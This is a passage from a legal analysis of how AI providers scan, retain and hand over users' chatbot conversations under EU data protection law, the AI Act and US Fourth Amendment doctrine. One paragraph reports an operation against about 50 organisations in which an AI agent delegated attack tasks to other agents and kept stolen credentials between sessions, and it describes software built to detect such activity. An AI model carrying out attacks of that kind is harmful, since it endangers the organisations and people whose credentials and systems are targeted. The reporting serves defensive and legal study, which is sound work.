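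Searching saved chat histories needs a separate justification. The student may want last year's conversations to stay in her account, and the provider can store them for her, but that does not automatically entitle it to search them again each time it adds a danger to its list.

The three largest providers publish different retention periods for their consumer services. The table draws on OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* and the privacy notices from Google and OpenAI.

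| Provider | Ordinary conversations | Flagged or reviewed conversations |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days; temporary chats up to 30 days | No stated limit for banned content or accounts |
| Anthropic | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | Up to 2 years for the text, up to 7 years for the classifier's scores |
| Google | 18 months by default, or 3 months, 36 months or indefinitely if the user chooses; 72 hours for temporary chats or when the user has turned off saving | Up to 3 years for chats that human reviewers have seen, even if the user deletes them |

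All three companies reserve the right to keep data longer for legal or security reasons. Anthropic and Google also keep some conversations to improve their models. If a user allows training, Anthropic may keep a version of the conversations without identifying details for up to five years.

The retention periods for ordinary conversations look defensible because users mostly control them, but the periods for flagged conversations are more doubtful. Anthropic's two-year period applies when its automated systems flag a chat as a violation, and the company publishes no shorter period for flags that a reviewer dismisses. If the student's innocent question stayed on file for two years, she would have a strong complaint that the company no longer needed it. The Board warns that some detection technology has rather high error rates, so other users would be in the same position.

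There is a case for keeping scores for seven years, because a score contains far less private information than a conversation and a series of scores can reveal a user who tries again every few months. But a score can be kept for five years after the text is deleted, when nobody can check whether it was right. The GDPR requires personal data to be accurate and lets people have errors corrected, and both are difficult without the text.

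OpenAI's policy gives reasons for keeping data about banned users, such as preventing further abuse, but doesn't state how long it keeps the data. The GDPR allows a company that cannot give a retention period to publish its criteria for setting one, so the omission is not unlawful in itself. After *Schrems v Meta*, though, a regulator would probably want an internal deadline for deletion. Google disconnects reviewed chats from the user's account before sending them to outside reviewers, which reduces the intrusion unless the user has typed her own name into the chat.

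### Zero retention for the strongest models

Businesses can sometimes negotiate a contract under which the provider keeps none of their prompts or answers. Without one, Anthropic promises in *How long do you store my organization's data?* to delete material from its programming interface within 30 days, though the same two- and seven-year periods apply to flagged chats. OpenAI keeps the logs it uses to detect abuse of its programming interface for up to 30 days, or longer if it reasonably needs them to protect its services or other people from harm.

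Both companies now limit zero retention for their most capable models. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists six models subject to the 30-day rule of June 2026. The latest, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, joined the list on 9 November. Eligible customers may use the Fable models without retention, but only temporarily and mainly for internal business applications. Anthropic can withdraw this arrangement.

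OpenAI has publicly defended zero retention against its rival, but its terms allow exceptions. OpenAI can make a model ineligible for zero retention for a particular customer by giving written notice. It may then store that customer's content in encrypted form, which staff may not read unless the law requires them to. If it reasonably needs to investigate or prevent "severe risk activity", it may instead keep the content that its classifiers flag and let staff read it. The two companies are therefore closer in practice than their public disagreement suggests.

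Anthropic's replacement for zero retention is Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which stores the logs in cloud storage that the customer controls. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, software analyses a rolling window of traffic, checks for signs that someone has stolen the customer's credentials, and sends its flags to the customer's own staff. In *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, Pogorelec (2026) reports that a public beta began in November and describes an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which an AI agent delegated attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions. A scanner that checked one request at a time could easily have missed this operation.

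The new system affects the necessity test. If Anthropic can detect such attacks on a bank's account without holding the logs, a regulator can ask why it needs to keep other customers' logs. Anthropic can reasonably answer that consumers have no security team to receive flags and no cloud account in which to store logs, but this is less convincing for a company that has both. The GDPR also still applies to logs held by the customer, which now stores conversations by its staff and clients and needs its own legal basis for doing so. Employment law may also restrict what it does with them.

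### Sensitive data

The student's epilepsy is harder to process lawfully because it is health data. Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing data that reveal someone's health, religion, political opinions or sex life, among other things, unless a listed exception applies, and legitimate interests are not one of the exceptions.

The Court of Justice reads the prohibition broadly. In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* it held that a company's intentions are irrelevant, so a provider is not exempt just because it was looking for weapons and not for information about epilepsy. If a company collects data in a batch and cannot separate the items, one sensitive item brings the whole batch under the prohibition.

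None of the exceptions fits well. Explicit consent has the same weakness as ordinary consent. Another exception covers data that people have manifestly made public, but a conversation with a chatbot is private. Even when someone has spoken publicly, the exception is limited. In *Schrems v Meta*, the Court held that Schrems's public statement about his sexual orientation did not allow Facebook to process other data about his orientation for advertising. The exception for substantial public interest requires a basis in EU or national law, and no EU law provides one for weapons scanning.

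Read literally, Article 9 would make almost any scan of free text unlawful. The provider's best argument against this reading comes from *GC and Others v CNIL* (2019). Search engines inevitably index pages that contain sensitive data, and the Court did not require them to check every page in advance. It applied the prohibition only within the limits of the operator's responsibilities and capabilities, through checks made after a person's request. A provider could ask for similar treatment, since it too handles sensitive information without seeking it. The comparison is flawed, however, because search engines index what others have published, while the provider has chosen to examine private conversations.

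Regulators will probably tolerate a classifier that ignores health information and does not store it. They are much less likely to tolerate one that uses a person's religion, politics or mental health to predict whether she is dangerous, even though a safety team may want to know an attacker's beliefs. A national law with proper safeguards would be a safer legal basis for either.

### Criminal offences and shared ban lists

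Article 10 restricts data about criminal convictions and offences even more tightly. A company may process such data only under the control of an official authority, or where EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards.

A record that the student asked about nerve agents is not data about an offence, but a note saying that a user tried to make sarin comes much closer. In *GC and Others v CNIL* the Court held that information about criminal proceedings can fall under the rule on offence data even if nobody is convicted. It has not settled whether a private company's own suspicion is enough. A cautious provider would record the conduct it saw and the term of use the user broke, and leave out accusations of crime.

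Neutral wording is unlikely to make a shared list of banned users lawful. Providers have good reason to want one, because a person banned by one company can open an account with another the same day. OpenAI reserves the right to share personal data with "industry peers" when it finds a breach of its terms or wants to protect the public. But if several companies exchanged the names of people they had banned for weapons misuse, each entry would amount to an accusation, however it was worded. The companies would be running a private register of suspected offenders, which Article 10 seems designed to prevent. A student flagged by mistake could also lose access to every leading model at once.

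National law can allow such lists. In the Netherlands, companies that want to share a blacklist of suspected offenders can apply to the data protection authority for a licence, and banks exchange fraud warnings under rules the authority has approved. No comparable scheme covers the whole EU. Until one does, providers are safer sharing descriptions of attack methods, such as the wording of a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards, than sharing the identities of the people who used them.

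### Automatic bans

If software closes the student's account without human involvement, Article 22 may apply. It prohibits solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, unless the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented. Even then, the company must provide safeguards, which usually include the right to have a human reconsider the decision.

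The leading case is *SCHUFA* (2023). A bank refused a woman a loan after the German credit agency SCHUFA supplied a poor score for her. SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated the score and that the bank had made the decision. The Court of Justice held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if someone else "draws strongly" on it. Article 22 can therefore still apply when a human makes the final decision, if that person nearly always follows the machine. The Board's guidelines apply this reasoning to content moderation. By analogy, a provider that sent a rival a risk score could be responsible for the ban the rival then imposed.

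Whether a ban affects someone significantly depends on the person. The Board thinks that decisions to suspend abusive users from online platforms may well significantly affect their rights. Dutch courts have gone further in particular cases. In 2023 Amsterdam's court of appeal found that human involvement in Uber's dismissal of drivers for suspected fraud had been little more than symbolic. A year later the city's district court applied Article 22 to X, which had automatically made a user's account harder to find after its software linked one of his posts to child sexual exploitation. A student who loses a study aid could also bring a case, but it would be weaker than that of a developer whose business runs on the model.

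A provider can avoid most of the legal risk by having a trained reviewer, with the authority and time to disagree with the classifier, read the conversation before a ban. Software can still block a single answer, and can probably suspend an account briefly until someone looks at it. Hiding the text to protect privacy makes proper review harder. When OpenAI monitors customers with zero retention, its staff see only the category and severity of an alert unless the customer chooses to share more. A reviewer with only that information can hardly avoid drawing strongly on the alert. The legal risk is smaller for these customers because most are companies, and Article 22 protects only individuals.

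### The impact assessment

The provider must write a data protection impact assessment before it starts scanning if the processing is likely to pose a high risk to people. The Board expects voluntary detection to meet several of the usual criteria for high risk, including scoring people, monitoring them systematically and making automated decisions about them. Scanning every prompt in a popular app would also be large-scale processing, which is another of the criteria.

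The assessment must describe the scan, explain why it is necessary and proportionate, and set out the risks and the measures that reduce them. For the weapons classifier, the provider should at least record how often it is wrong, whether it flags chemists or speakers of particular languages more often than other users, who reads flagged conversations and when they are deleted. If the risk remains high despite these measures, the provider must consult its data protection authority before scanning. The authority then has eight weeks to give advice and can extend that period by six weeks.

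Companies do not have to publish these assessments, so outsiders rarely know how well a provider has justified its choices. But if the Digital Services Act applies to the service, the provider must report publicly on its automated moderation, including indicators of its accuracy.

### What the AI Act requires companies to keep

Although the GDPR pushes providers to delete data, the EU's AI Act requires some of them to keep it. Under Article 12, high-risk AI systems, such as tools that sort job applications, must be able to record events automatically while they run, so that people can trace risks and check performance. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Article 26(6) places the same duty on organisations that use the system.

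Both articles let other laws, particularly "Union law on the protection of personal data", change the six-month period. More generally, the AI Act does not affect the GDPR (Article 2(7)). But the GDPR allows companies to refuse to erase data they are legally required to keep, so each law appears to defer to the other. The sensible solution is to keep the log for six months but put as little personal data in it as possible. An entry can record the time, the model version and the type of error without reproducing what the user wrote.

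These duties would not help the provider in the example keep the student's conversation, because a general chatbot is not usually a high-risk system. They also do not apply yet. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that an amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 August 2028 as the start date for AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates. Article 72, which requires providers to collect and analyse data on how their systems perform after sale, also covers only high-risk systems, so it will probably have no practical effect before those dates.

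Since August 2025, Article 55 of the AI Act has required providers of the most capable general-purpose models to track and document serious incidents and report them to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Providers that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice commit to reporting a death within ten days of learning that their model was involved, and to keeping their incident records for at least five years.

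If someone used the model in a real attack, Article 55 would give the provider a good reason to keep that person's conversations, but it is a poor basis for reading everyone's in advance. Under the Board's guidelines, a company can rely on a legal obligation only if it is clear, precise and foreseeable, and Article 55 does not mention users' conversations. The provider could cite its Article 55 duty to assess and reduce systemic risks as evidence that its interest in scanning is legitimate, but it would still have to pass the rest of the legitimate-interests test.

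### Logs that others can demand

Logs that a company keeps for safety can end up with people who want them for other purposes. In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs in *The New York Times*'s copyright suit. The newspaper wanted evidence that ChatGPT reproduced its articles, and it feared that users who had got around its paywall with ChatGPT would delete their chats.

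OpenAI's normal promise to delete logs did not prevent their preservation, because its policy allows longer storage where the law or security requires it. The duty to preserve new logs ended in September 2025, but OpenAI had to keep what it had already saved. In November the judge ordered it to hand over a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, and a district judge upheld that order in January 2026. The users were not parties to the case. Customers with zero-retention contracts were unaffected, because OpenAI had no logs of theirs to preserve.

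Article 6 of the GDPR accepts a legal obligation as a basis for processing only if it comes from EU or member-state law, so an American order does not qualify. A company that must preserve European users' chats for a foreign court needs another basis, most likely its legitimate interest in defending itself. Article 48 also restricts transfers of personal data that foreign courts demand. The case gives European regulators a practical reason to insist on short retention, because a company cannot be made to hand over chats it has already deleted.

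### The stalled reform of the GDPR

In November 2025 the Commission proposed amending the GDPR as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. A new Article 88c would have confirmed that companies can rely on legitimate interests to develop and operate AI. This would have settled the easiest part of the legitimate-interests test for a provider that scans prompts. But the proposal also gave people an unconditional right to object, which might have made the rest of the test harder to meet. If that right had covered misuse detection, anyone planning an attack could have opted out of having their prompts scanned.

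The Council's draft of 21 May 2026 deleted Article 88c and moved much of its wording into the preamble, according to Barczentewicz (2026), in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*. The draft also removed the unconditional right to object, which leaves AI companies with the ordinary balancing test. It still prohibits solely automated decisions in principle. It drops a narrower definition of personal data that might have helped companies that replace names with codes. It keeps an exception for sensitive data that developers collect incidentally when they train models, but expressly excludes data from users' prompts. A provider would therefore still have no clear answer to the student's complaint about her epilepsy.

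Barczentewicz, who had argued for the Commission's version, objects that the Council leaves too many questions to the Board. Campaigners against the reform, by contrast, fear that it will weaken people's rights. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus is going on summer break. Your rights are not* (2026) reports that a group of member states led by Germany and Poland blocked the draft at the end of June, and that some governments and companies wanted broader exceptions for AI. In mid-July the proposal was still before the Council and the Parliament.

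## What may the US government require of AI providers?

The United States has no general data protection law like the GDPR, so providers can scan their users' conversations with fairly few legal constraints. The government has much less freedom. Officers probably need a warrant to read a particular user's conversations, and if a statute ordered providers to search everyone's, courts would probably treat those searches as the government's own. Congress has more freedom to require providers to report dangers they find or keep limited records. These predictions are based mostly on court rulings about bank accounts, phone locations and abuse images.

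### What the statutes protect

Congress passed the main statute, the Electronic Communications Privacy Act, in 1986. One part, the Stored Communications Act, limits what companies may disclose from the communications they hold for the public, and sets out which orders officers need to obtain them. Another part, the Wiretap Act, prohibits intercepting communications in transit. The statute gives the strongest protection to "contents", meaning information about the substance, purport or meaning of a communication, and less to names, payment details and connection records.

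Prompts and replies probably count as contents, even though only a machine receives the prompt. In *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, the Stanford researcher Riana Pfefferkorn writes that American courts have treated exchanges between a browser and a website as electronic communications for over 20 years. Courts have counted search queries and the details people enter in online forms as contents. She also cites the surveillance lawyers Stephanie Pell and Richard Salgado, who argue from the Act's drafting history that a communication does not have to involve a second person. The EU's ePrivacy rules probably lead to the opposite result.

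The Act covers only companies that let people send and receive communications, or that store or process data for the public. Brookings' *It's time for Congress to update a 40-year-old surveillance law* lists OpenAI among them, along with Google and Verizon. According to *Old Doctrines, New Terrain*, the law firm Perkins Coie's account of a 2026 conference panel, the panellists thought the Act covered many chatbots but accepted that its outdated definitions could lead a court to disagree.

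OpenAI has already relied on the Act in court, without success. Victims of the February 2026 school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, their families and the provincial government sued the company in California. The Canadian Press reported in *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) that the judge had ordered the publication of the shooter's exchanges with ChatGPT. According to Faisal's *Judge Orders OpenAI to Release Tumbler Ridge Shooter's ChatGPT Logs* (2026), the judge ruled on 3 December that OpenAI had shown no compelling reason for secrecy, and allowed it to black out only material such as weapons instructions. The dispute was about sealing court records, so it is weak evidence of what the police need before they can demand a user's chats.

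The Act also has gaps. Pell and Salgado (2026) explain in *Installing a Content Patch in the Stored Communications Act* that, on some readings, officers can obtain the contents of communications without a warrant once they are more than 180 days old or the user has opened them. Pell and Salgado want Congress to replace these rules with a single warrant requirement. OpenAI already requires a warrant or its equivalent. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, has a looser policy that also mentions subpoenas and court orders.

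#### When the provider itself may read

The Stored Communications Act does not stop a company from looking at what it stores on its own servers. The Wiretap Act is a greater obstacle to scanning prompts as they arrive, but it has broad exceptions. *Balancing Safety and Privacy* (De Mello Barreto, 2025) lists consent, the ordinary course of business, and protecting the provider's rights and property. Scanning for people who use a model to plan attacks fits the last exception fairly well. A provider could also argue that it is a party to the conversation, since the Wiretap Act generally lets a party record what it receives.

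Providers can easily claim that users consented, but the claim is easy to dispute. MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026) reports that OpenAI argued in August 2026 that a user could not sue over the disclosure of her prompts because she had accepted its terms and privacy policy. De Mello Barreto notes that lawyers often question whether a privacy policy is enough to establish consent.

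A provider needs a separate exception to give the contents of communications to the government, such as consent, a report of child abuse material or an emergency. Carsten Rosenow, whose criminal case is discussed below, sued Yahoo and Facebook for investigating his accounts and giving his messages to federal agents. The judge in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California dismissed one version of the claim in 2024, and Rosenow filed another (*Rosenow v. Facebook, Inc*, 2025).

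A California appeal court decision threatened this whole scheme in July 2024. The court reasoned that Snap and Meta fell outside the Stored Communications Act's ban on disclosure because they could use their customers' content for their own business. By that reasoning, users of an AI provider that scanned conversations or trained models on them could lose the Act's protection. Pell and Salgado (2024), in *Privacy Protections of the Stored Communications Act Gutted by California Court*, called the decision "a whopper". The state's supreme court agreed to review it.

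### From bank records to phone locations

The Fourth Amendment matters more than the statutes because Congress cannot repeal it and because a defendant can ask a court to exclude evidence that officers obtained by violating it. The Stored Communications Act does not provide that remedy.

For decades the Fourth Amendment gave little protection to records held by companies. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Supreme Court held that a bank customer had no reasonable expectation of privacy in his cheques and deposit slips, because he had voluntarily shared them with the bank. *Smith v. Maryland* (1979) applied the same reasoning to the phone numbers a person dials. Under this "third-party doctrine", people who reveal something to a company take the risk that the company will pass it on to the government. Read literally, the doctrine would leave every conversation with a chatbot unprotected.

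Courts have since narrowed the doctrine. In *United States v. Warshak* (2010), investigators had obtained about 27,000 of a businessman's emails from his internet company without a warrant. The Sixth Circuit appeals court held that people can expect privacy in emails that a provider stores for them, much as they can in letters. *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) concerned seven days of records showing which phone masts a robbery suspect's phone had used. The Supreme Court required a warrant because the records revealed so much about his life and because people need a phone to take part in modern society. It called its decision narrow, and lower courts disagreed about how far to extend it.

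The U.S. Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) extended it considerably. In May 2019 a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, of $195,000. The police had no suspect, so they obtained a warrant requiring Google to search its Location History, which recorded users' positions every two minutes or so. Google first supplied anonymous data on 19 people who had been within 150 metres of the building around the time of the robbery. The officers chose nine of them to examine more closely and then three to identify by name, including Okello Chatrie.

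On 29 June 2026 the Court held, by six votes to three, that obtaining this data was a search. The government argued that two hours of movements revealed little. Justice Kagan, who wrote for five of the six, answered that a single trip to a psychiatrist or a defence lawyer can be private, and that the Amendment applies even to small intrusions. The government also argued that Chatrie had chosen to switch Location History on. Kagan replied that almost everything people do on a smartphone requires a similar choice, and that they do not give up their privacy by doing "the ordinary things cell-phone users do".

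#### What *Chatrie* means for conversations

This reasoning fits chatbots well. Kagan compared Location History to emails, documents, photographs and calendars, which users reasonably regard as their own even when Google stores them. A saved conversation about a failing marriage is at least as private as a calendar entry. Justice Gorsuch, who cast the sixth vote, would have abandoned the privacy test and asked whether the data were Chatrie's property. He thought they were, partly because Google's terms described them as the user's information and let him edit, export or delete them. Chatbot users can often delete their conversations too, so courts could require a warrant under either approach.

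The government's best reply is that a prompt is addressed to the company. Google's users did not want anyone at Google to study their movements, whereas someone who types a question wants the provider's system to process it. Judge Sidney Stein used a similar argument in January 2026, when he upheld the order for OpenAI's chat logs in the *New York Times* case. According to Common Dreams, he considered the users' privacy interests weaker than those of people whose calls are wiretapped, because the users had given the material to OpenAI voluntarily. But he was deciding what one company owed another in a civil suit, and he ruled before *Chatrie*. The Supreme Court was also not persuaded that Google's users had truly shared their Location History, even though Google used it to improve its own products.

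The panel that Perkins Coie describes warned that a court might find a weaker expectation of privacy when a conversation passes through several companies' agents and plug-ins. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (May 2026) found that federal courts had not yet decided whether users can expect privacy in their chatbot histories. After *Chatrie*, they will probably decide that users can. A warrant would then be the main safeguard, since other protections are weak. For example, Best Lawyers notes that a federal judge in Manhattan refused to treat a defendant's conversations with Anthropic's Claude as privileged communications with a lawyer.

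In *Chatrie*, the majority did not decide whether the warrant was valid and sent that question back to the appeal court. Justices Jackson and Sotomayor would have held it invalid because the officers decided for themselves whose data to examine more closely. Chatrie himself will probably gain nothing even if the warrant is held invalid, because American courts usually admit evidence that officers gathered in good faith under a warrant later found defective.

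### Reverse searches of prompts

In *Chatrie*, the police demanded a reverse search, in which they start from a place or a phrase and make a company identify everyone who matches it. Google received its first such warrant for location data in 2016 and more than 11,000 in 2020. It later moved Location History onto users' own devices, so it can no longer search that data for the police.

The first known federal warrant for ChatGPT data, from 2025, was an unusually narrow reverse search. Homeland Security agents were looking for the administrator of several child abuse sites on the dark web. He had told an undercover agent that he used ChatGPT and had asked it what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from *Star Trek*. The warrant required OpenAI to supply the name, internet addresses and other details of the user who had entered this prompt on about 18 April 2025 and received particular replies.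 OpenAI sent a spreadsheet. According to heise online's *Precedent*, the investigators did not need the data in the end, because the suspect had revealed enough about his life in the forum chats.

Pfefferkorn, in *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant*, considers the warrant properly limited because the agents sought one person, whom they already had good reason to suspect, and two long replies made a false match very unlikely. But she worries that later warrants could be broader. If OpenAI can find the account behind one prompt, it can presumably list every account that entered a more common one. A warrant for everybody who asked about growing anthrax in the past year would cover students, vets and novelists, and the police would have no reason to suspect any particular one of them.

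Courts disagree about such warrants. The Fifth Circuit held in 2024 that location warrants of the *Chatrie* type are "general warrants", the open-ended kind that the Fourth Amendment was written to prevent. When police want to identify everyone who typed certain words into Google, Colorado's supreme court required a warrant in a 2023 ruling but Pennsylvania's did not in 2025, according to Paul, Weiss, another law firm. The Pennsylvania decision looks vulnerable after *Chatrie*. But the UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) notes that nobody yet knows whether officers can draft a valid location warrant.

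No federal statute specifically addresses reverse searches, and the law professor Paul Ohm doubts that the Stored Communications Act authorises them. The Regulatory Review's *The Fourth Amendment Gap in the National AI Framework* recommends a statute that would require a judge's approval at each stage, limit reverse searches to serious felonies and make the police delete data they collected unlawfully.

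If Congress ordered every provider to scan all conversations for help with biological weapons and report the results, this would be a reverse search with no crime to investigate and no end date. A judge who doubts a search of one hour of location data around a robbed credit union would have more reason to doubt this one. To defend the order, the government could argue that the provider does the searching.

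### When a company's search becomes the state's

The police can usually use evidence that a company finds on its own initiative. In *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984), FedEx employees opened a damaged package, found white powder and called federal agents, who looked inside without a warrant. The Supreme Court held that this was not a search, because the agents learned nothing that the employees had not already learned. A defendant can defeat this private-search rule by showing that the government prompted the company's search, or that officers looked at more than the company had.

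#### Duties and pressure

The law on child abuse material shows how far Congress can go without directing a company's searches. Section 2258A of the federal criminal code requires online providers to report such material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) once they know of it, but expressly does not require them to look for it. OpenAI reported 31,500 pieces of content to NCMEC in the second half of 2024.

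Yahoo and Facebook investigated Rosenow's accounts and reported what they found, and he was convicted. He argued that their duty to report had made the companies agents of the state. The Ninth Circuit disagreed in 2022, reasoning that "mandated reporting is different than mandated searching" and that the companies were free not to search. Other courts have ruled similarly. The Law Reporters' *Wisconsin Supreme Court* (2026) describes a unanimous February decision that Google had not acted for the government when it flagged abuse images in a user's photo library.

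By contrast, *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989) concerned federal rules that required railways to test workers for drugs and alcohol after serious accidents and permitted tests in some other situations. The Supreme Court applied the Fourth Amendment to the optional tests too, because the government had removed the legal barriers to them, made clear that it preferred testing, and claimed a share of the results.

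An order to scan for weapons plans would clearly make the scanning a government search. In *Chatrie*, Gorsuch cited *Skinner* when he wrote that the government carried out a search as soon as it compelled Google to go through the data. The effect of softer measures is less certain. If Congress protected providers from lawsuits only when they scanned, or an agency threatened to withhold contracts from those that did not, a defendant could argue that providers were no longer free to choose. A general statement that officials welcome scanning would probably not make it a government search.

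#### Looking further than the company did

In *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), AOL's software matched one image attached to an email with a known abuse image. AOL forwarded the email unopened to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), where an analyst opened it and all four attachments. The Tenth Circuit, in an opinion by then-Judge Gorsuch, held that NCMEC was part of the government or its agent, and that its search went further than AOL's. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), Google's software matched four images in a user's account with known abuse images. An officer opened them without a warrant, though no Google employee had looked at them. The Ninth Circuit held that he needed a warrant.

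The appeal courts are now split on whether officers may open an exact match without a warrant. The D.C. Circuit's *United States of America v. Stephen Johnson* (31 July 2026) counts two circuits that allow it and three that do not. In Johnson's case, Google's software could also flag altered copies, or videos containing only part of a known video. The judges knew of no court that had applied the private-search rule to an inexact match, and they declined to do so. They assumed that the detective had needed a warrant, but upheld the conviction because he had later relied in good faith on a magistrate's advice.

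A flag from an AI classifier is much further from an exact match. A high score for "attack planning" is a prediction about a conversation that none of the provider's staff has read, so an officer who opened it would learn much more than they knew. If a reviewer has read the conversation first, the officer can probably read the same passages without a warrant, but not the rest of the user's history. Human review before a report therefore helps American prosecutors, although European courts require it to protect users.

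No court appears to have ruled in 2026 on whether the police may use evidence that an AI company flagged from a user's conversation. The closest decisions concern evidence that officers found on their own. *Palisades Fire Suspect Can't Toss Warrants, ChatGPT Images* (Clough, 2026) reports that a federal judge in California refused in April to suppress ChatGPT images of a burning city, which investigators had found on an arson suspect's phone under a warrant. The law on reporting may change. In a June brief, the privacy group PPSA (2026) asked the Supreme Court to consider whether a government search occurs when an agent examines files that a company had to report but had not viewed.

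### Banks and hotels as models

A monitoring law could require providers to keep records rather than search. Its supporters would start with *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), in which the Supreme Court upheld the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970. The Act made banks record their customers' identities, keep copies of many transactions and report large cash dealings. The Court reasoned that keeping the records was not itself a search, because the government could not see them without legal process, and that the reports covered defined types of transaction with a clear link to crime.

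A law requiring AI providers to verify and record their customers' identities would have a good chance of being upheld under *Shultz*. Compulsory storage of conversations is a closer question. The government could say that nobody reads the logs until a judge issues a warrant. Users could answer that the Court in *Shultz* was considering bank records, and that *Chatrie* treats private documents differently. They could also use Gorsuch's property argument, since a law that forbids deletion takes away one of the rights that made the data Chatrie's own. Two of the justices who upheld the Bank Secrecy Act warned that wider reporting duties could intrude on people's associations and beliefs. A law requiring providers to keep flagged conversations for a short period would be much more likely to be upheld than one requiring them to keep everyone's for a long period.

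Banks must now also watch for suspicious transactions and report them. That duty is easy to defend only because *Miller* gives customers no expectation of privacy in their bank records. If conversations with AI are protected, the duty is not a good precedent for requiring providers to scan them.

Inspection laws also affect the company's own rights. *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) concerned a rule that required hotels to keep details of their guests for 90 days and show them to any police officer who asked. The owners did not challenge the record-keeping. The Supreme Court struck down the inspection requirement by five votes to four because a hotel that objected could not put its case to a neutral decision-maker before facing a penalty. The Court also refused to treat hotels as a "closely regulated" industry, where inspectors have more freedom. It had recognised only four such industries,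 including mining and firearms dealing, so AI providers would probably not qualify without a much longer history of regulation.

*Airbnb v. City of New York* (2019) concerned regular reports rather than visits. The city had ordered home-sharing websites to hand over information about all their hosts every month to help it find illegal rentals. A federal judge blocked the law before it took effect. He thought it likely to violate the Fourth Amendment because it demanded records on such a scale without suspicion about particular hosts. A statute that made AI providers send the government every flagged conversation each month would be open to the same challenge, and conversations are more private than rental listings. Courts would be more likely to let inspectors demand a classifier's error rates or safety test results, provided that the company could contest the demand before complying.

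The Airbnb case also shows that providers and users would do better to seek an order blocking a scanning law at the outset than to wait for a defendant to challenge it. Under *Illinois v. Krull* (1987), courts normally admit evidence that officers gathered in reasonable reliance on a statute, even if a court later strikes the statute down. Defendants could therefore be convicted for years before the law's defects helped any of them. People who challenge secret surveillance often fail because they cannot prove that it affects them, but a law that covers every user would remove that difficulty.

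### Could catastrophe be a "special need"?

Courts sometimes allow searches without a warrant or individual suspicion when the government has a "special need" beyond ordinary law enforcement. *Skinner* is again the leading example. The Supreme Court found that the drug tests were searches but upheld them, in part because an impaired train driver can kill many people before anyone notices a problem. The tests were also meant to prevent accidents rather than to convict workers.

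Supporters of scanning for biological weapons could say the same about a user who is close to making one. They would also cite *MacWade v. Kelly* (2006), in which the appeals court in New York upheld random bag searches introduced on the subway after the bombings in Madrid and London. The searches looked only for explosives and took little time, and passengers could refuse and leave.

In other cases, the Supreme Court ruled against the government. In *City of Indianapolis v. Edmond* (2000), it rejected roadblocks meant to find drugs. It said that the gravity of a threat does not alone decide what methods police may use, although it would almost certainly allow a roadblock to stop an imminent terrorist attack. In *Ferguson v. City of Charleston* (2001), a public hospital tested pregnant patients for cocaine and gave positive results to the police. The Court held that the hospital's wish to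 get women into treatment did not justify a programme that relied on the threat of arrest.

A weapons scan that reported users to the FBI would closely resemble the hospital's programme. The government could more plausibly claim a special need for a scan that only blocked the answer, or that sent an alert to a public health agency that could not pass it to prosecutors. But that scan would still read the private conversations of many millions of people indefinitely, whereas railway workers had taken a regulated job and subway passengers could walk away. Courts might uphold a temporary scan in response to intelligence about a particular plot, but probably not a permanent one, unless judges came to see AI-assisted attacks as a constant and well-documented danger.

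### Narrow monitoring or a warrant every time

De Mello Barreto, writing for the Institute for Law & AI, makes the most careful case for a monitoring law. Under the present system, a banned user can move to another provider, and a duty only to report misuse may encourage companies to stop looking for it. The proposal would therefore have automated systems scan only for defined signs of catastrophic misuse, chiefly involving biological weapons and attacks on critical infrastructure. The law could forbid the bulk transfer of unflagged conversations, require deletion after a set time unless a warrant preserved the data, and bar the police from using the results for lesser crimes. An independent board would watch for expansion of the monitoring, and users could sue over improper access.

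These safeguards deal well with what happens after a flag, but they do less about the scan itself, which would still be a state-ordered search of everyone without suspicion. De Mello Barreto concedes that blanket monitoring could be unconstitutional, and *Chatrie* has since weakened the proposal's legal position. In 2025 the best argument against protecting prompts was that people type them deliberately, while a phone reports its location automatically. But the Supreme Court has now refused to treat a deliberate choice to use a service as a surrender of privacy.

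The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, argues that the Constitution requires the government to get a warrant for chat logs. It asks AI companies to fight bulk orders in court, warn users before complying with a demand, publish how many demands they receive, and store less data so that officers have less to request.

EFF overstated the law when it wrote that this protection "already exists", since no federal court had decided the point, but *Chatrie* has made its prediction much more likely to prove correct. Its position has a practical weakness, because a warrant requires grounds for suspicion, and someone who plans an attack alone with a chatbot may give none outside those conversations. Unless the provider checks the conversations, nobody will know there is a reason to seek a warrant. EFF addresses what the government may demand but not what companies should look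 for themselves, and its advice to keep less data would make patterns across several conversations harder to find.

Courts will probably side with EFF on access to conversations. They are more likely to accept de Mello Barreto's safeguards in a law about reporting and record-keeping than in one that compels scanning. Congress would run the least legal risk if it required providers to report specified threats they discover, made officers get a warrant for anything the provider's staff had not already read, and let companies decide whether to scan. The drawback is that a provider could lawfully choose not to scan.

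## When may or must a provider report a user to the police?

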